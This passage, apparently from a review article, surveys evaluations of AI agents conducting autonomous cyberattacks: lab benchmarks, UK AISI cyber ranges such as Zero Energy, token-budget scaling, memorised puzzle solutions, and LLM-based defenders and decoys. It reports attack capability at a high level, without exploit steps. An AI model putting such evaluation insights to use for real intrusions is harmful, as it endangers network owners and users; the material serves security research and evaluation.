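Lovelace and colleagues investigated which of these weaknesses holds agents back on longer attacks. Their older system ran Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on a university's computers. The model proposed each command, and a person typed it in without offering advice. The newer system used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked without a person.

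The older system solved the easiest machine in all five attempts but did not solve the other two. The researchers had divided each attack into 14 subtasks. The older system completed seven in its only attempt on one of the unsolved machines, and nine and seven in its two attempts on the other. The newer system solved each machine in all three attempts, at an average cost of between about $0.80 and $6.

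The researchers warn that this comparison is descriptive and doesn't show what caused the improvement, since the model, harness, degree of autonomy and memory handling all changed together. The open-weight model ran only in the older system, so the result is weak evidence of what open-weight models can do in general. The samples are also tiny. An agent that solved a given machine half the time would still succeed in three straight attempts about one time in eight.

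The newer system's perfect success rate also depends on which runs the researchers counted. They excluded runs that ended because of a technical fault, a refusal by the model's provider, or a step limit reached while the agent was still making progress. These exclusions make sense for a study of how agents reason, but the success rate applies only to runs without such interruptions.

To test whether memory was limiting the two systems, Lovelace and colleagues gave each one extra access to its own earlier findings, but neither did any better. The older system took almost three times as long to reason at each step. On one machine, the newer system needed fewer decisions (6.3 on average instead of 9.0), a difference the researchers don't distinguish from chance. They tried the extra memory only on machines that each system already solved every time, so the success rate had no room to rise. In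 the newer system, the agent never repeated earlier work even without the extra memory. The researchers acknowledge that the failure they wanted to prevent didn't occur, so the experiment shows only that extra memory didn't help with attacks this short.

Their evidence for planning comes from failed runs. In all three of the older system's stalled runs, the agent had relevant findings in its record but kept varying an approach that wasn't working. In one of these runs, the agent also clearly forgot information, but the run ended with it misreading a clue it had already found. The researchers then ran the newer system, with Claude Opus 5, three times on a machine that required a much longer attack, and all three runs failed. The agent used almost all of its 60 allowed decisions to examine and test the same two services in ever finer detail. It didn't try to exploit anything in two of the runs,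 and all four of its exploit attempts in the third failed.

Lovelace and colleagues suggest on this basis that attack capability may grow with models' ability to plan, and that better memory will matter less. The long runs seem to rule out simple forgetting, because the agent never set itself the same task twice. But they are also consistent with a failure of belief, since an agent that hasn't recognised the weakness in front of it will keep looking, which may be a sensible plan given what it believes.

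The four studies probably disagree about the main cause of failure because they tested different things. Several of the systems in the April study discarded much of their history, so forgetting was common. The newer system in the September study kept a complete record, so its failures came from other weaknesses. The February study found that the length of the attack matters too. Missing tools and knowledge caused 68% of failures on the short web puzzles, whereas errors in using what the agent already had caused 79% of failures on the five-host network.

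### What happens when researchers reveal part of the answer

The benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 is much harder than the web puzzles. One half contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The agent receives only the application's address and has to find and exploit as many vulnerabilities as it can. The other half tests post-exploitation, in which the agent starts from the entry point of an internal network and tries to take over as many machines as possible. The eight networks contain 156 internal machines, of which 113 are decoys.

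The researchers tested six combinations of model and harness, with three runs of each. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, with 14.5% of the web tasks and 15.0% of the post-exploitation tasks, but the second figure excludes 12 runs in which it refused to continue for safety reasons. The weakest combination, which used Kimi 2.6, solved 3.0% and 5.7%.

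These scores are for models from spring 2026, and the companies behind the two leading models have since released newer ones. In August, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate records of agents' runs. By September, Lovelace and colleagues were using later Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with hints. On the web tasks, they first told the agent which pages contained a vulnerability, and then also what kind it was. On the networks, they first supplied a map, and then details of the weaknesses. With the fuller hints, the best score doubled to 33.0% on the web tasks and rose to 46.3% on the networks. In POMDP terms, the hints give the agent a much better initial belief and leave everything else unchanged, so the rise in scores indicates how much of the difficulty comes from hidden information. But even with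 the fuller hints, the best agent failed on two thirds of the web vulnerabilities, so uncertainty about the target can't explain all of the difficulty.

Most of the gain on the web tasks came from learning which pages to attack. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities that were two interactions away from the application's front page, but only 11% of those that were six away. On the internal networks, a map alone helped several agents very little, because they still had to work out which machine to attack and how to reach it. Agents also wasted many steps on hosts with no usable weakness. In one case, agents broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for login details that led further into the network. This looks like a failure of planning, since the login details were available to them.

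A score of 16.1% may also understate how dangerous the agent is, because it measures the share of all vulnerabilities found, while an intruder often needs only one. Over its three runs, GPT-5.5 found 31 different vulnerabilities across 12 of the 15 applications. Not every vulnerability gives an attacker a foothold, but an organisation that runs one of those 12 applications could still be at risk even though the agent missed most of the other vulnerabilities.

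### How far the scores depend on the test

An agent's results can vary widely between runs. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 web vulnerabilities in at least one of three runs, a best-of-three score of 28.2%, and found 17 in at least two. Together with its average score of 16.1%, this implies that it found only about five in all three. If every vulnerability had the same 16.1% chance of being found in each run, the best-of-three score would have been about 41%, so some are much easier for the agent to find than others. The average is the better measure for a single attempt, and the best-of-three score is more relevant when an attacker can try again unnoticed.

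The harness can matter as much as the model. In the April study, 13 specialised systems used the same DeepSeek model on the same puzzles, and their scores ranged from 18 to 88. Two general-purpose coding agents, given only brief instructions, scored 72 and 69, and both outscored nine of the 13 specialised systems. The researchers also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in two of the systems, where it scored 17 points more than DeepSeek in one and 4 points fewer in the other. Some of Gemini's failures in the second system occurred because the harness cut off runs that were close to a solution. A low score therefore can't show that a model is incapable of a task, because it may reflect the harness more than the model.

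Missing tools have the same effect. The agents in the May study had no web browser, so they failed every puzzle that required one, even though they had correctly identified the weakness. Spending limits can also cause failures. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, which covers six newer models and 240 public challenges, allows $3 of model use per attempt and counts any run that exceeds the limit as a failure, whereas Lovelace and colleagues would have excluded some of those runs.

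### Answers the models may have seen

Many of the targets are public, and some have published solutions. If a solution was in the training data, the model may recall it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison of one agent's results on old puzzles and in live competitions. The comparison found 71 cases where the agent recalled a flag from training instead of solving the puzzle.

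Knowledge from training can be a legitimate advantage. Knowing the common weaknesses of widely used software also helps real attackers, and it gives an agent a better initial belief about any target. But a memorised flag is useful only on the puzzle it came from. An agent that remembers it has no uncertainty left to resolve, much like the simulated agents that had memorised their training networks.

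The risk differs between the studies. All three practice machines in the September comparison have published solutions, and the researchers say they can't rule out that the models recalled them. The same applies to the 13 machines in the February study. The web puzzles are somewhat safer because their creators wrote them from scratch, didn't release official solutions, and marked the files so that AI developers could exclude them from training data, though nothing guarantees that developers do. Of the 110 vulnerabilities in the June benchmark, more than half were already public, but 18 were unknown to the public when the researchers found them.

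The best evidence that agents can succeed without remembered solutions comes from a live competition. Between May and August 2025, Deng and colleagues entered their system in a contest to break into 13 newly released machines, whose solutions were kept secret until the season ended. The system solved ten and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the hardest category. In the laboratory, it never solved one of the 13 older machines, which used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. It correctly identified the service but abandoned it after three failed attempts.

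## Attacks on whole simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading AI models before and after their release. It has tracked their hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning chatbots and then with capture-the-flag tasks. Its hardest tests now take place on cyber ranges. Much of the public evidence on whether AI can complete a long attack without help comes from three of these ranges: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

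### Why AISI moved beyond puzzles

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade because a program only has to check whether the agent found the right string. But the result is only a pass or fail, and players publish solutions to well-known puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives further reasons to use simulated networks instead. Most puzzles run only on Linux, while company networks also contain Windows machines. A typical puzzle has a handful of containers, which are lightweight substitutes for full machines, and each can reach all the others. A quick scan therefore reveals the whole layout and removes much of the uncertainty that makes a penetration test difficult.

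Puzzles also contain few false leads and require little patient searching, because people who solve them for fun would find that boring. Someone attacking a company network has to do a lot of patient searching and may follow a series of weaknesses that leads nowhere. Ghanem wanted to measure this kind of work. Puzzles rarely include the monitoring that defenders rely on, either.

AISI found no existing range that suited its purpose, so it built its own, with real operating systems on virtual machines. Some developers had designed ranges for the reinforcement learning agents of the early 2020s. Others had built them to train people, usually with a narrow choice of actions around one weakness. Automatic range generators assemble networks from stock parts, so a document on one machine is unlikely to contain a clue about another part of the network. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare because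 the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

### What a run consists of

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 hosts in four subnets. Its builders added weaknesses that form a 32-step attack chain, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected internal database. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

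In each run, one agent receives a goal and a set of tools, then works without human help until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. AISI sets the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The budget limits the length of a run, as the horizon does in a POMDP. The largest budget on this range is 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the harness condenses older parts of the record as the run goes on. The paper also groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, so that a run that falls short still shows roughly how far the agent got.

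The task is easier than a real intrusion in two ways. The agent can count on a way through the network because the builders included one. Nobody responds to alarms, so a failed action has no penalty beyond the tokens it uses.

### The first study

AISI's first study of the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the start of that period, averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from the end, averaged 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before with the same number of tokens. The best single run completed 22 steps.

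The study estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, including about 6 hours for the first 22 steps, which the best run completed. That averages about 16 minutes for each of those steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten. The best run therefore completed more than two thirds of the steps, but they account for less than half of the estimated time.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* raised the estimated human time for the same range to 20 hours, and the July report repeated that figure. Neither publication explained the change. It affects comparisons with human working time, but not the number of steps or complete attacks that a model achieves. A model that solved The Last Ones half the time would seem to have a time horizon of 14 hours on the earlier estimate and 20 on the later one.

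The study also used Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (the computers that run physical machinery). The most recent models completed between 1.2 and 1.4 steps on average, and no run completed more than three. This was an improvement on earlier models, which had not reliably completed any steps.

### What a larger budget buys

Progress on the ranges rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the study found no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with the smaller budget and, in AISI's April results, 16 with the larger one. A line through those two points is

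steps = 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million),

so each doubling of the budget adds almost two steps. The person running the agent needs no technical skill to get this improvement. It isn't expensive either, since AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85.

Spending more would still be a poor way to finish the attack with that model. If the trend continued, which is not guaranteed, an average of 32 steps would take nearly 400 times the largest budget, or more than $30,000 a run. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. That is about as large a gain as Opus 4.6 got from a tenfold increase in its budget.

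AISI had found a similar pattern on single tasks in March 2026, in research with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models released in November 2025 gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. Many earlier models had levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or couldn't plan far ahead. Researchers found the same weaknesses in the logs of failed laboratory runs. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens allowed the newer models to solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

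A test with a small budget can therefore miss a dangerous ability. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. It is less clear how far this applies outside hacking. The March report cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue for all software engineering tasks. AISI later ran models with large budgets in several other fields, including software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and concluded that fixed budgets can understate what agents, especially newer ones, can do.

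For an attacker who can try repeatedly, the price of one run matters less than the price of one success. Irregular proposed measuring it as

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes.

In a hypothetical example, if each attempt costs $85 and 30% of attempts succeed, the cost per success is about $283. The cost per success is high when the token budget for each attempt is very small, because nearly every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or settled on a fruitless path. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern in their data on difficult tasks.

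### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By May, when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview.

| Published in 2026 | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | Not solved |
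| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | No result given |

Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones precisely. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much almost one time in five. The result on Cooling Tower is more informative, because no model had completed that range before. AISI had warned in April that the earlier failure there was weak evidence about attacks on industrial equipment, because the agent had got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

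In the simple chain model, completing all 32 steps in three runs out of ten implies a 96.3% success rate per step, and completing them in six out of ten implies only 98.4%.

The runs don't fit that model very well. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten runs in April, including the three complete ones, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. If every step had been equally likely to end the run, the failed runs would have averaged about 12. The agent was evidently more reliable early in the attack than in the later steps, which would also take a human expert longer.

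AISI's July report also covered two Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the leading models. AISI notes that one can't tell from the record of a stalled run whether the agent lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Lovelace and colleagues had tried to settle the same question with single machines.

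The open-weight models were much cheaper. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts would help much only if the runs fail for different reasons.

Both ranges represent small, weakly protected networks. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack such a network once it had access, but that the tests did not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

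### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing commercially sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the target. An attacker would have to find a route that the builders had missed or had not managed to close.

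The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), which draws on AISI's technical report, the range has separate areas for office work, administration and research, a dedicated computer for the administrators' most sensitive tasks, and automated protection on individual machines. The agent's only guidance was the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area.

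AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut the other one short. It was slower and more expensive, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. None of the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from July, reached the goal. AISI cautions that a longer run, a larger token budget or other instructions could have changed that result.

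A model that solved the range only 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the result doesn't prove that the model would never fail. Even a 78% success rate would be higher than the best AISI had reported on The Last Ones, which it considers significantly easier, though it can't say by how much. The median run used fewer tokens than AISI allows on The Last Ones, so the improvement did not depend on a larger budget. Because every run succeeded, each success cost roughly as much as a single run.

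The range took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold for much longer. The title refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press coverage contrasted this with the five months spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, which does not show how long human attackers would have taken.

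Several conditions of the test favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. AISI also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI treats the runs as if the attacker had already gained a foothold.

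Because of the mistake, the result is weak evidence about breaking in from outside. The mistake matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the agent also starts with access to the network. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from attacking within the network, with one starting point outside the network and another at an existing foothold.

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and respond. The median run took 15 hours, which would give such a team a long time to notice an intruder, but the test can't show whether the team would do so. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well on nested virtual machines, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. These gaps make the network less secure than its design suggests, though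 real organisations often have gaps too, not necessarily the same ones.

Other differences from real networks could have helped or hindered the models. The range is small, which leaves an attacker less to search, but it also has fewer forgotten accounts and outdated machines to exploit, and no real users to deceive. It has no cloud systems, and AISI acknowledges that a network run entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. The models had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't look anything up.

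### Attacks that were not on a list

AISI says that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research" during their runs. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Attackers limited to a fixed list of actions, such as Core Security's planner and the agents trained in simulators, can't do this. Zero Energy's designers had not added a weakness to match any such list, so a planner might well have found nothing that worked.

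In POMDP notation, a hypothesis that nobody had written down adds a state to *S*, which Bayes' rule can't do. An experiment designed to test that hypothesis can add an observation to Ω that no standard scan would produce, and a newly built tool adds an action to *A*. Miller and colleagues' system could add newly discovered hosts and accounts to its knowledge, but the Astra models also developed techniques themselves.

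A POMDP large enough to describe this result could not have been used to predict it, because nobody could specify an initial belief over so many states or compute a policy from it. Its *A* would contain every program the agent could possibly write, and its *S* every configuration a computer could have. A defender of the formal approach could still consistently say that the models merely found a good policy in this POMDP, and that nothing was really new.

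This kind of research is less clearly a new ability. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had attack routes deliberately built in, so agents had little need to invent techniques there. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, published in June, GPT-5.5 had already written its own attack and found a previously unknown vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is better evidence of a real change, because the two newer models faced the same network.

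### A floor, and for which abilities

AISI, as quoted by Thesis9, describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It believes the models can probably do more than solve that range. A better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI also thinks the results support both models' rating of "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that OpenAI defines partly by the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

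The argument that the results show the models' minimum level of ability is sound for what the range tested, such as finding weaknesses and moving through a protected network from the inside. It doesn't apply to untested abilities such as stealth, which the range couldn't measure because nobody was monitoring the network.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reserved about one of the same models. It reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities and that attackers using it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluations don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy had good security by the standards of a company network, but the models began with unintended access and one protection was off.

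Irregular also tested skills separately. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of Irregular's short network-attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 100% of the tasks on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. On evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so better evasion apparently does not explain why the newer model solved a network that the older one had failed to solve.

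## Models and experiments that include a defender

Zero Energy had no security team, and most of the models and simulators described so far have no defender either. On a network that somebody is watching, the attacker's knowledge goes out of date, and any action may raise an alarm that ends the attack.

Alarms mainly reduce an attacker's ability to recover from errors. In the simple chain model, an attacker that succeeds on 95% of its attempts completes all 32 steps 92% of the time if it can retry each failed step once, and 19% of the time if it can't retry. If it can retry but half of all failed attempts alert a defender who then ends the attack, it completes them 43% of the time.

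### Knowledge that goes out of date

A full model of an attacker and a defender who both act on partial information is a partially observable stochastic game, which is even harder to solve than a POMDP. Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni (2020) included the defender more simply in *POMDP + Information-Decay*. They observed that an attacker learns about the defender only through changes in the network. The attacker therefore needs only an estimate of how quickly the defender changes the network, not a model of how the defender thinks.

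That estimate is a single number, the information decay factor *d*. At each step, every fact about the network that the attacker is not changing or checking at that moment has a probability *d* of changing. If the fact has *m* possible values, it keeps its present value with probability 1 − *d* and moves to each of the others with probability *d* ÷ (*m* − 1). For a fact with two values, such as whether a port is open, the chance that an accurate observation is still correct after *n* steps is

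½ + ½(1 − 2*d*)ⁿ.

With *d* = 0.1, that probability is 66% after five steps and 55% after ten, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The attacker should therefore act quickly on what it learns or check it again before relying on it. With *d* = 0, nothing changes unless the attacker changes it, as in the 2012 model by Sarraute and colleagues.

An attacker rarely knows *d* in advance. In a second version of the model, *d* is part of the hidden state, and the attacker revises its belief about *d* as it finds out how often its information is wrong. Allowing ten possible values of *d* makes the state space ten times as large.

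Schwartz and colleagues tested both versions in simulation. The first scenario used a single host from the 2012 study and a defender that opened ports, closed them or changed the operating system at random. In the second, the attacker had to steal data from a workstation on a network of two machines, which took at least five steps. They also tested the second scenario with a defender that planned by solving its own POMDP and had a monitoring tool that was right 90% of the time. They ran 1,000 simulations of up to 100 steps for each experiment.

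The new attackers earned significantly more than an attacker that ignored the defender, against both the planning defender and the random one. They stole the data in every simulation against the planning defender. An attacker that always knew the defender's next move did even better against the planning defender, but it did worse than the new attackers against the random defender because it had planned for the wrong opponent.

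The value of *d* mattered little between 0.05 and 0.45. At higher values, the attacker became over-cautious and wasted steps repeating actions. This makes sense for facts with two values, because at *d* = 0.5 an observation gives no information after one step.

The attacker's perfect success rate against the planning defender also shows how lenient the test was. The defender could undo the attacker's progress but couldn't end the attempt, and the attacker had 100 steps for an attack that might need only five. In the attacker's model, *d* doesn't depend on how much noise the attacker makes. The model therefore captures well how the attacker's knowledge goes out of date, but it can represent the danger of detection only as a penalty in the reward.

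### The defender cannot see the attacker either

Defenders see alerts, login records and network traffic, all of which ordinary users also produce. They have to infer from these whether anyone has broken in and how far the intruder has got. That makes intrusion response a POMDP too, with the attacker's progress as the hidden state.

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, reduce the defender's problem to choosing, at each step, whether to wait or to block all outside access to the network. Blocking ends any intrusion but also cuts off every legitimate user. The defender earns 10 points for each step the service keeps running and 100 for blocking during an intrusion. It loses 100 for each step of an intrusion and 100 for blocking when there is none.

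They prove that an optimal policy has a simple form: block as soon as the belief that an intrusion is under way, *b*, reaches some threshold. The rewards give a rough idea of where the threshold lies. Blocking now has an expected reward of 100*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 200*b* − 100. In the model, an intrusion has a 20% chance of starting at each step, so waiting for one step and then blocking has an expected reward of

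(10 − 100*b*) + 200(0.2 + 0.8*b*) − 100 = 60*b* − 50.

Blocking now is better only if *b* is above about 36%. The true threshold may be higher, because waiting also brings new alerts. If blocking by mistake lost 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would be 72% by the same calculation, so a defender with more to lose from a false alarm has to give an intruder more time.

To find out what alerts look like in practice, Hammar and Stadler ran attacks on an emulated network of 31 components and took measurements over 11,000 steps of 30 seconds each. They then trained defenders by reinforcement learning in a simulator based on these measurements. The learned policies came close to the best possible result and behaved much as the theory predicts, usually blocking access once the total number of alerts passed about 130. Blocking at the first alert was too early in 80% of simulations, and always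 blocking at the sixth step was too early in 50%.

The attackers in this experiment followed a fixed sequence of actions. Intrusions were also far more common than on a real network, starting after two and a half minutes on average. If a burst of alerts is 100 times as likely during an intrusion as at other times, it raises the probability of an intrusion from 20% to 96%, but from one in 10,000 to only 1%. In the second case, blocking access would nearly always be a mistake.

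*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, September 2026) gives the defender more choices. In its emulated industrial network, three supervisory computers control two water tanks. The defender sees only how many data packets pass between parts of the network, and can reset one computer, one tank's process or the whole system. A corrupted tank process adds 10 points of damage per step. Resetting the whole system adds 12, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a brief disruption.

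There were too many states to compute the belief exactly. The best of their defenders approximated it with 500 guesses at the true state, which it revised after each observation. If the attacker controlled a certain computer in 100 of the guesses, the defender gave that a probability of 20%. In 20 runs on the emulated network against each of three types of attacker, the damage was close to the average for a defender that could see everything. Defenders that used only the latest set of packet counts, or the last four sets, did worse. Simon and colleagues' attackers also learned best from an organised record of what they had seen.

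These results apply to one small network and to the attack types used in training. The model also assumes that resets take effect immediately and omits the safety rules that limit when an operator may interrupt an industrial process.

### Language-model defenders

Language models could in principle respond to attacks they weren't trained on, but they can't practically read everything a network records. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) found that even the best model they tried on raw logs was 3.7 times too slow to keep up, and less than 4% of what it flagged was a real threat. In their system, other software first condenses the logs into possible signs of attack. Fixed rules respond immediately to the clear cases, and a language model looks for connections over time among the rest.

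They tested the system with seven series of attacks on two practice networks. In a case where the evidence was too noisy for a fixed rule, the defender lost all five protected assets using the rules alone and none using the rules and the model together. The attackers switched to prepared alternatives when something failed, but didn't study the defender and adapt. Boboila and colleagues describe the defender's dilemma much like the stopping problem: by the time the evidence is certain, the attacker has moved on, and acting earlier risks disrupting legitimate work.

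Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used language models as both attacker and defender. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one that an organisation can run on its own computers. The researchers counted captured flags on two simpler networks, and machines under the attacker's full control on two more realistic ranges.

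| Network | Defence | Attacker's result | Share of undefended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | None | 6 flags | |
| | One host defended | 4 flags | 67% |
| | All hosts defended | 0 flags | 0% |
| 30 hosts | None | 20 flags | |
| | One host defended | 18–21 flags | 90–105% |
| | All hosts defended | 0 flags | 0% |
| Company range | None | 11 machines | |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 machines | 55% |
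| | Smaller model | 11 machines | 100% |
| Military range | None | 16 machines | |
| | Either model | 0 machines | 0% |

Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers summarise these results differently. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that defenders reduced attacker success *to* 0–55%, while Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, write that defenders reduced it *by* 0–55%. "To" is correct. On the company range, the attacker still captured six of the 11 machines it had captured without a defender, so its success fell to 55%, a reduction of 45%. Complete prevention is a reduction of 100%, which is outside "by 0–55%". But even "to 0–55%" is too favourable as a summary of every test, because it leaves out the smaller model's failure on the company range and the networks where only one host had a defender.

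The defenders' complete successes on the simpler networks also had a drawback that the score doesn't measure. On the 30-host network, the defenders blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable, which stopped the attacker but would have stopped everyone else from using the servers too. Hammar and Stadler's scoring would have penalised this heavily.

The results on the company and military ranges are less certain than the table suggests, because each defended result comes from a single session. On the company range, an earlier undefended session had also ended with six machines, after several workstations crashed, so the defender may not have caused the fall from 11 to six. With the defender, the attack took 12 hours instead of four, but the attacker still gained control of the whole Windows domain. On the military range, the undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over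 several sessions and captured only three machines in the first four hours. The defended sessions lasted less than seven hours, so lack of time may explain some of the apparent protection.

Balassone and colleagues later ran 20 more contests on the same two ranges, with the attacker imitating five known hacking groups. The attacker broke into the company range in all ten contests there, capturing between 2 and 12 machines, while the defenders held the military range or reached a stalemate in all ten of the others. This pattern was the same for every imitated group and defender model. The network's existing security apparently mattered more than which model defended it, although these contests included no undefended runs for comparison.

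In both studies, the defender had administrative access to the network and a 30-minute head start. Network owners normally have that access, but they rarely know when an attack is about to begin.

### Decoys

Defenders can also mislead an attacker with decoys, such as fake machines, files or passwords. In POMDP terms, a decoy changes what the attacker can infer from an observation. If many of the attractive machines on a network are fake, finding one is much weaker evidence of a real way in. Decoys can also serve as alarms, because legitimate users have no reason to touch them.

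Researchers first tested defensive deception on people. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on individual machines prevented participants from completing a data-theft task and left them more confused and surprised. *The Tularosa Study*, a larger experiment by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, had more than 130 professional attackers try to penetrate a network. It separately varied whether the network contained decoys and whether participants had been told about deception, which is useful because someone who expects decoys may distrust real discoveries even on a network that has none.

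An early test of decoys against a language-model agent gave a promising but weak result. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with decoys, which were arranged in three different ways. It directed about 90% of its commands at the decoys. If the decoys had no effect, there would still be about a 6% chance that both successes occurred in the trials without them.

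*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects on web applications with known vulnerabilities. Before an attack, a language model studies each application and plans decoys for it, without being told where the real weakness is. When a visitor uses a decoy or otherwise clearly behaves like an attacker, the system sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

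| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used in designing the defence | 26 | 5 |
| Open-source attack system, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| Open-source attack system, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The new tasks are the best evidence, because Roh and colleagues had not used them to design the defence. The decoys worked even though the researchers had told the attackers in every condition to be suspicious of convenient shortcuts. The open-source system reported a fake secret as real in 30 of its 120 runs with decoys.

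In about half of those runs, the system's attack worked on the isolated copy. The defence had diverted the attacker without making it less capable, so a harmful request that arrives before the switch to the copy can still do damage. In the laboratory, the defence could attribute every request to the right visitor, which is harder on a public website. Roh and colleagues describe another defence that left the real weakness reachable alongside the decoys, and it reduced attackers' success only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

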